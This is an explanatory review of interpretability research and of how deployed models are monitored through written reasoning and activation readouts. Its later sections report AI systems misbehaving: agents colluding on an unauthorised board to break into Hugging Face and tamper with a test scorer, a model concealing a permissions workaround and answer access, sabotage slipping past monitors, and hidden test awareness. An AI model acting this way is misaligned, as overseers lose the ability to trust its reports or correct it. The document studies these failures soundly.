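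Two studies of language models in 2023 had discouraging results. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic studied a one-layer model and had a rater score its neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers turned from neurons to extracted features.

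### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. He argues that neurons are mostly readable after all and that the field, himself included, misread the early evidence. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

That paper also described a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several dog-detecting neurons. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car signal in a combination of neurons that later neurons would read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

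He blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small networks should have had the most confusing neurons, and they did not. This is good evidence against superposition in the neurons of that image network, but a language model has to store many more unrelated facts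 and might behave differently.

Cammarata thinks most remaining mixed neurons developed in a way that makes sense, through a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts neuron poles, each of which is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many modern models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs push the stream in opposite directions and can have different functions.

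Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

These percentages depend on what the auditor counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. This neuron often detects that "boat" is about to come next, but the tool looked only at the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. He regards any single score as a rough guide. The change from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress either, since the two audits used different models, tools and standards.

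### How many neurons a token needs

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these ideas more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP layers of such a model contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The team also traced what activated each neuron and how later neurons used its output, then grouped the results into modes, or kinds of use. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This test differs from checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because texts that look unrelated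 may require the same computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity figures come from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

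| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second each, reading the labels of 286,000 neurons for one token would take a person 79 hours. The interventions showed that a much smaller circuit determines the answer on many prompts, so explaining one choice doesn't require reading them all. But accounting for nearly everything the model does on a token takes more reading as models grow.

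In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions whether the neurons are as sparse as they look. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though a better ranking lowers the share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. None of these measurements tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

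### Looking at what neurons add

A neuron can be much easier to understand from what it contributes than from what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

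Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can still promote different concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different parts of the model.

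### The dispute over superposition

Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that mixed neurons are different from superposition and don't prove it. For example, a layer could have exactly as many features as neurons, all at right angles to one another, but in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the layer stored no extra ones.

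Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream needs compression more because many layers share it. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the connections between them remain hard to read.

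Some evidence still favours units other than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found the components easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about modern architectures.

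Another objection concerns the text that researchers test models on. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises both Goodfire texts but notes that people first studied models' internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text might do something else on an unusual prompt. A count based on ordinary text can't rule this out, even if it covers every neuron.

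### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A survey of features starts with another trained model. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, a sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

activation = Σ strength(*f*) × direction(*f*) + remainder

Each feature *f* has a fixed direction and a strength that measures how active the feature is on this input. A transcoder's approximation of a layer leaves the same kind of remainder.

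The usual error score squares the error, so a small score can mean a large remainder. If the squared error is 10% of the activation's squared size, the remainder is about 32% (√0.1) of the activation's size. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a squared error of 21.7%, so on this measure the part it misses is nearly half as large as the true output.

The remainder can contain concepts too rare for the autoencoder to have learned. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of their "dark matter" to transcoders too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. They add that researchers' descriptions of features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. Even a perfect reconstruction would therefore leave something unexplained, because people would read these descriptions rather than the numbers.

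Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that more features may not be enough. Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations accurately and still contain polysemantic features and cause errors in the model's behaviour. Claflin suggests that networks also store information about how features combine, which a simple sum of features misses. This hypothesis could explain why a list of features can be nearly complete by the usual score and still be a poor guide to behaviour.

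### Reading the weights without a prompt

Attribution graphs show which connections mattered on one prompt. For a map of the whole network, researchers need connections that are the same on every prompt. These are called virtual weights:

virtual weight(*f* → *g*) = direction that *f* writes · direction that *g* reads

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the virtual weight is large and positive, an active feature *f* tends to activate feature *g*.

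Ameisen and colleagues got good results for addition by limiting the map to features that are active on sums. The virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret and agreed with the lookup tables from the graphs of single sums. Limiting the map also removed most of the misleading connections that make a complete map hard to read.

Those connections arise from superposition in the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when features share a small number of dimensions, the weights between them get squeezed together too. In the example of the five arrows spaced around a circle, suppose the network only has to copy each feature to its own output. This requires five connections, each with a weight of 1. Because the arrows overlap, the map also shows weights of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between arrows further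 apart. Of its 25 connections, 20 serve no purpose, and researchers call these interference weights.

Researchers can't remove the interference weights by deleting small weights, since the interference weight of −0.81 is nearly as large as the useful ones. Training a second copy of the network from a different random starting point can help, because the useful weights tend to agree between the copies and the interference weights don't. Researchers can also remove each weight and see whether the model gets worse. Both approaches become impractical for large models, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding whole networks, and they report that attribution graphs were largely a way to avoid it.

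### A complete map of a one-layer model

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), they replaced the model's 1,024 neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights.

One of the largest weights, the strongest direct connection from "IN", made no sense. It promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so it makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE".

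To separate such weights from useful ones, the team measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises without it. The formula for effectiveness is approximately

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Var(effect on each token's score)

The variance counts each possible next token according to its probability. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's score. If the token has a probability of 50%, the result is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it has a probability of 0.1%, the result is only about 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a very unlikely token.

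The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. But the remaining weights did not form a readable program. In a random sample, about 48% of the weights were helpful on average, which suggests that even this model has tens of millions of weights to interpret. Keeping only enough weights to account for 90% of the total helpfulness would still leave about eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

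Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much, and suspect that the parts themselves are the problem. For example, expressing a simple rule about a language or a part of speech as a list of tokens might take thousands of separate connections.

Their measurements also take too much computation to apply to a large model. A method that needs less computation is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can remove important inhibitory weights. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active at the same time, so the connection looks unused. The link between a familiar name and the features for declining a question in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an example.

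Attention also makes a network's connections harder to map. Kamath and colleagues point out that features at different positions in the text can influence each other only through attention. A fixed weight can show what a head would carry from one position to another, but whether the head attends there depends on the rest of the prompt. A complete map would need to list the connections and give rules for where each head attends.

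### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into pieces, with the aim that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. It does not require researchers to choose neurons or features in advance.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied such a method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Earlier versions had worked on toy models and one layer of GPT-2 Small. The new method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

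*W* = Σ *u* × *v*ᵀ + remainder

Each piece measures how much of the pattern *v* is in its input and writes that amount of the pattern *u* to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Training is also designed to keep the remainder small.

A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers should be able to turn down or switch off a piece with an importance of 0 without changing the answer, but they have to leave a piece with an importance of 1 alone. Training rewards low importance, so that the explanation uses few pieces, and penalises any change in the output.

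The hardest part of the test is that switching off any combination of the unimportant pieces must not change the answer. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, so a simpler test might classify both as unimportant. The method searches for the combination whose removal affects the answer most, so it would detect that removing only one changes the answer. Braun and colleagues call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

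The test is less informative about backups. If either of two pieces is enough to produce an answer, the method can mark one as important and ignore the other, since removing the ignored piece doesn't change the answer. The result would correctly and compactly describe one way to reach the answer, but not every way.

On the 67-million-parameter model, the method struck a better balance than transcoders between using few pieces and reproducing the output. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting. The researchers could also follow computations that several attention heads carry out together, which is difficult when each head is analyzed separately. They edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the expected effect.

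That edit is promising because it tests an understanding of the weights as well as the activations. However, it concerned one small behaviour, and Qwen3-32B is nearly 500 times as large as the model they studied. Turner and colleagues also expect interference to remain, as similar false connections between the pieces, which still pass information through the shared residual stream. The method is relevant to the dispute about neurons, since Linsefors notes that it found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If superposition were packing many extra mechanisms into those layers, one would expect more.

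### Labels written by AI

No one could label millions of parts by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. On Neuronpedia, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled a feature from Qwen3-32B "clamping". The label could refer to a surgical clamp, a workshop tool or a limit on a number in a computer program. The feature's page draws on 16,384 pieces of text of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. A use that occurs once in ten million tokens would probably not appear there.

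AI agents can improve labels by running experiments, and researchers can test the labels in several ways. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons and then gave the descriptions to another model:

- **Detection.** The model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. When the researchers switched off the neuron and used these predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
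- **Writing new text.** The model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Simulation is a harder test than detection because the description must predict how active the neuron is and at which words. Random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentions only a neuron's most common use could pass the detection test and still miss a rare one. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. The simulation result applies only when the neuron is strongly active. Writing new text shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does.

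Some labels can come from the weights rather than a collection of texts. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Circuit Insights*, a transcoder's weights can reveal the meaning of features that depend mainly on the current token, without a large dataset or a language model to explain them. For features that depend on context, the method first extracts the circuit that activates them and gives it to a language model, so that the explanation is based on more than a list of texts.

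Even an imperfect catalogue can be useful for tasks that require finding only some of the relevant neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. Their detectors generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them.

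### Why a list of labels is not an explanation

Labels describe the parts of a model one at a time, but the model's behaviour depends on how those parts combine. Two models might each have one feature for requests about weapons and another for fiction. One model might refuse whenever the weapons feature is active, and the other only when the weapons feature is active and the fiction feature is not. The labels would be the same in both models, but the models would respond differently to a novelist asking about weapons for a story. To tell the models apart, researchers need to know what the later parts of each network do with the two features.

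The prediction of "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows how this can happen in a real model. Turner and colleagues split the model's output into contributions from the direct path, attention and the MLP layer. The direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". All three also gave "E" a fairly high score, so it had the highest total when the model added the scores together. Someone who correctly labelled each path by its top-scoring token would still have predicted the wrong output.

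Facts can also depend on many parts at once. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Each of these neurons could be interpreted, and most represented concepts related to the fact, but no single one contained the answer.

Circuits supply some of the missing information because they show how labelled parts affect one another. Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits for particular tasks, such as naming a state's capital. A survey of the whole network would also need circuits for everything else the model does.

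## Observation of deployed models: written reasoning, internal readouts and investigations

Even with a complete catalogue of a network's parts, we wouldn't know which ones matter when people use the model for real work. To find out, developers have to watch the model in use, where a sample is much larger and messier than one short prompt about Dallas.

### Why real use is harder to sample

Much of that work now goes to agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it runs one command. Those tokens took 2,000 forward passes, and at one or two hours per attribution graph, a researcher would need one or two working years to trace them all.

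The cause of a bad decision can also be far from the decision. An agent might read a misleading file in its third step, write a summary of it, and act on the summary a hundred steps later. A graph of the final step would trace the action back only to the words of the summary. If another agent wrote the file, part of the explanation lies in a different run of the model.

Storage is also a practical problem, because activations take up far more space than text. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers and a residual stream of 8,000 numbers, each stored in two bytes, recording the stream takes about one megabyte per token, while the text takes about four bytes. Over a million tokens, that is a terabyte of activations and four megabytes of text, so it makes sense to keep the text. Anyone with the exact text can recompute the activations later, almost exactly, but only if they also have the model.

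Testing a model before release doesn't remove the need to monitor it in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures and began monitoring the full sequence of the agent's steps. Statistical bounds calculated from a clean test record would not have helped, because they apply only to conditions like those in the test.

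### Written reasoning as a sample

For long tasks, the most practical sample is the reasoning the model writes down. It is good evidence for two reasons. First, a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. On a hard enough problem, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. Second, training has left models in the habit of writing down plans even when they don't need to. The second reason is much more fragile than the first.

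A monitor is usually another AI system that reads the text and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can work far better than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs. To measure this, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a score that multiplies two rates:

monitorability = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases cleared

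A monitor that flags everything scores zero, since it clears no harmless cases. One that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is weak, if it colludes with the model, or if the model evades it. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. The paper proposes a separate indicator for each condition so that developers can see which one failed first.

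A test of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much monitoring depends on the model narrating its intentions. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that summarised the system card (the developer's report of its tests on a model), no sabotage on the most realistic software benchmark escaped a monitor that read the model's reasoning, but 9.2% went undetected when the model did not narrate its intentions.

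### Reasoning that models don't write down

If models can do more reasoning inside a single forward pass, they have less need to write it out. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this indirectly at OpenAI by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can change what their written reasoning looks like when asked (controllability). A model that scores high on both could, in principle, solve a problem internally while writing out different reasoning.

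They found that the ability to work without writing improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

An average surprise of three bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The basic aim of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid improving silent reasoning as a side effect. Some architectural changes also improve it. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

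draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and asked every leading developer to publish its own figures. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a half-satirical summary written by an AI system, gives the post's main estimate: an internal OpenAI model can do a task that takes a person about 25 minutes with no visible reasoning. The error bars run from 15 to 50 minutes, so this is a rough figure, but even its lower end covers a good deal of planning.

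Silent reasoning is hard to measure from outside a company because some models keep reasoning in writing when told not to. According to the same summary, the post excluded any Claude model that did so on more than 10% of samples. For the remaining models, it marked any sample with written reasoning as wrong. That marking can only lower a model's score, so it would tend to understate the model's ability to reason silently.

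OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has worried people more than any other model. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can take more sequential steps without writing more text. Barlark reports that on one benchmark, Astra without written reasoning scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend among earlier models. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes the debate that followed in September, in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

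The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and took it as good news. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and with more time to think. Eight months later, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase control. The two results may be compatible if the effect depends on the kind of training, but the earlier one is no longer very reassuring.

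Developers could also damage the evidence by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning a less reliable guide. For example, if a penalty for shortcuts led a model to keep taking them without mentioning them, anyone who counted only the written admissions would think the penalty was working well.

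A developer can avoid grading the reasoning and still have this problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that the reasoning becomes a worse guide when training rewards something other than what the developers intended. It also cites earlier work on spillover, in which pressure on the graded answer can change the reasoning too because the same network writes both.

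Written reasoning that describes a harmful plan is strong evidence that something is wrong. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and that evidence is getting weaker. This is the main practical argument for looking at activations as well.

### How the Jacobian lens turns activations into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is one of the cheaper ways to do this, because most of the work happens once, in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the procedure:

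1. Take the residual stream at one layer and one position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the stream at the final layer, both at that position and at every later one. The result is a table of sensitivities called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Repeat this for many positions in a thousand texts and average the tables. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation *h* from that layer, multiply it by J. This estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer in an average context.
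4. Apply the model's own unembedding to the result and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols,

word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J × *h*))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging in the second step is the main way the lens separates a concept from the model's particular uses of it. For example, an activation that stands for France makes the model more likely to write "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in a question about languages. With a single text, the lens would mix up the concept with the model's use of it in that text. Averaging over a thousand texts tends to cancel the particular uses, leaving a general tendency to mention France.

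An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the unembedding directly. It gives nearly the same results in the last few layers and worse ones earlier, where the stream doesn't yet use the format of the output. The tuned lens is instead trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps before it.

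Typically, no more than about 25 of the lens's word directions are meaningfully active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens does not describe the other 90% or more.

### Tests of the lens

Words that make sense don't prove that the model uses them. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "Rugby".

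They repeated the swap across 14 categories with a control. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation when it was about to talk about that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the best combination of 16 word directions from the lens, which held only 6–7% of the concept's variation, and the remainder. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and counted how often each moved the new item into the model's top five answers.

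| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept that the lens can read | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers, the 5% fell to zero. This is good evidence that the lens finds what the model uses when it names something, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same part for everything it does.

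The team also looked for thoughts that never reach the output. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. In a similar test, a concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, and most often when the model was told to concentrate on it. A word in the readout can therefore reflect something the model was told to ignore.

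The most useful result for an investigator is a case where the lens did not show information the model had used. The team gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear anywhere in the lens's readout. When the question called for the label, by asking which part of speech was coming, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage.

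Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the global workspace, which, according to one theory, is the small selection of brain activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, accept several close similarities to the neuroscientific version of the theory, but also discuss the limits of the parallel and propose further tests. An investigator doesn't need the comparison to hold, because the meaning of the swap results doesn't depend on how the brain works.

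### The J++ lens

The original lens gives every position in its thousand texts the same weight, and some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, then combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses a better existing method for tracing influence backwards through the network and filters out spurious words.

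In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary. The method still produces one matrix per layer, averaged over contexts, so it can't represent an effect that reverses from one context to another.

### What investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to work with

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Around 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The inquiry is probably the best public example of investigators using written reasoning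 to explain a serious incident.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. According to the opening of the report, as reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Even if all three worked eight hours a day, they had less than seven minutes per transcript. Nobody can read a long agent run in that time, so any conclusion about all 1,300 has to rest more on searches and automated sorting than on close reading. To judge such a conclusion, readers need to know how much the searches missed as well as what they found.

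The written reasoning did show why the agents joined. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to their particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. The investigators also searched for signs that the agents meant to deceive people, but this motive seemed rare.

These findings are fairly convincing because the agents' stated reasons can be checked against their messages and actions. If an agent writes that it wants to understand the scorer and then spends hours collecting information about it, the agent has probably described at least part of its motive accurately. But the 700 agents' explanations are not independent evidence. The agents read each other's messages, so one agent's explanation could spread to many others. Most of the activity also came from a single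 internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%.

Greenblatt's account describes transcripts, messages and written reasoning, and mentions no analysis of activations. This limits the finding about deception in particular, because a search of the text would miss an agent that aimed to deceive people but never wrote about it. The agreement with OpenAI also left out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach, and events before and after that week were out of scope.

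The Decoder reports that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would try to find out what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Transcripts can help a lot in identifying the motives. To learn how they arose, investigators would need access to the training process, and probably to saved copies of the model from different stages of it.

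### Investigations that used internal readouts

Anthropic has gone further than this with its own models, since it can recompute activations for any transcript it has kept. The best-tested cases involve models whose faults the researchers already knew. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model trained to appease the biases of the systems that graded it, and the readout included "reward" and "bias". The readout for a model disposed to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". The lens can therefore reveal an intention produced by training, at least when researchers know roughly what to look for.

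In ordinary safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" even when the model's output gave no sign that it had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those concepts from the activations, the model behaved worse in some cases. This is stronger evidence than a list of words, because it suggests that recognising the test had kept the model from behaving worse.

Anthropic includes similar work in its safety reports. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, describes two cases in which the model covered up what it had done. In one, it had worked around missing permissions, and in the other, it had accessed the correct answer to a task. The card also covers measurements of the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, experiments that inhibited the internal representations behind that awareness,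 and unspoken awareness of being graded during training.

Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader. The model almost never put this awareness into words. In real deployment, the figure was about 3%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as by adding caveats, but not the code itself. An investigator who studied only these training episodes would have overestimated how common the awareness is in deployment by a factor of about eight.

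The figures for the newest models are higher, but they measure something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November. In an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no awareness of being tested, and a score of 6 or more means they connect that awareness to a concrete choice.

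| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card hardly estimates what this awareness does to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a fair one. A judge can connect a readout to a choice because the two appear close together and fit a sensible story, and that is how people came to misread earlier evidence about neurons. A 43% score is also compatible with the model making the same choice in nearly every case had it thought the situation was real.

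An experiment could measure the effect directly:

effect of awareness = rate of bad behaviour with awareness suppressed − rate in normal runs

If a model misbehaved in 2% of normal test runs and 5% of runs with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the normal tests would understate the problem by three percentage points. Researchers would also have to suppress unrelated concepts by the same amount, because any disturbance that large might make a model behave worse.

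### From a word in a readout to a cause

When "manipulation" appears in a readout, researchers can reasonably conclude that the model was representing something related to manipulation. The model might have been planning to manipulate someone, reading a news story about fraud, or following an instruction not to manipulate anyone. Researchers can tell which only by looking at the rest of the transcript.

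Scale makes this harder. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 involves real concealment, and the lens shows a suspicious word in 90% of those and in 1% of harmless ones. In a million transcripts, the lens would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A readout with these error rates would be useful for deciding which transcripts to examine, but nearly useless as proof that any one of them involves concealment.

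Showing that a concept caused an action requires an intervention, and in a long agent run it isn't obvious where to intervene. The agent may have formed its intention hours before it acted and written it into its notes. Removing the concept from the activations at the moment of action would then change nothing, since the model could read it back from the notes. Removing the concept throughout the run might disrupt so much that the agent never reaches the same decision.

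Training can also change what the readouts contain. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts. Removing those concepts largely undid the improvement, so in this case they contributed to the better behaviour. But a developer who trained a model mainly to produce reassuring readouts might get the words without the behaviour, just as a penalty for shortcuts might reduce how often a model admits to them but not how often it takes them.

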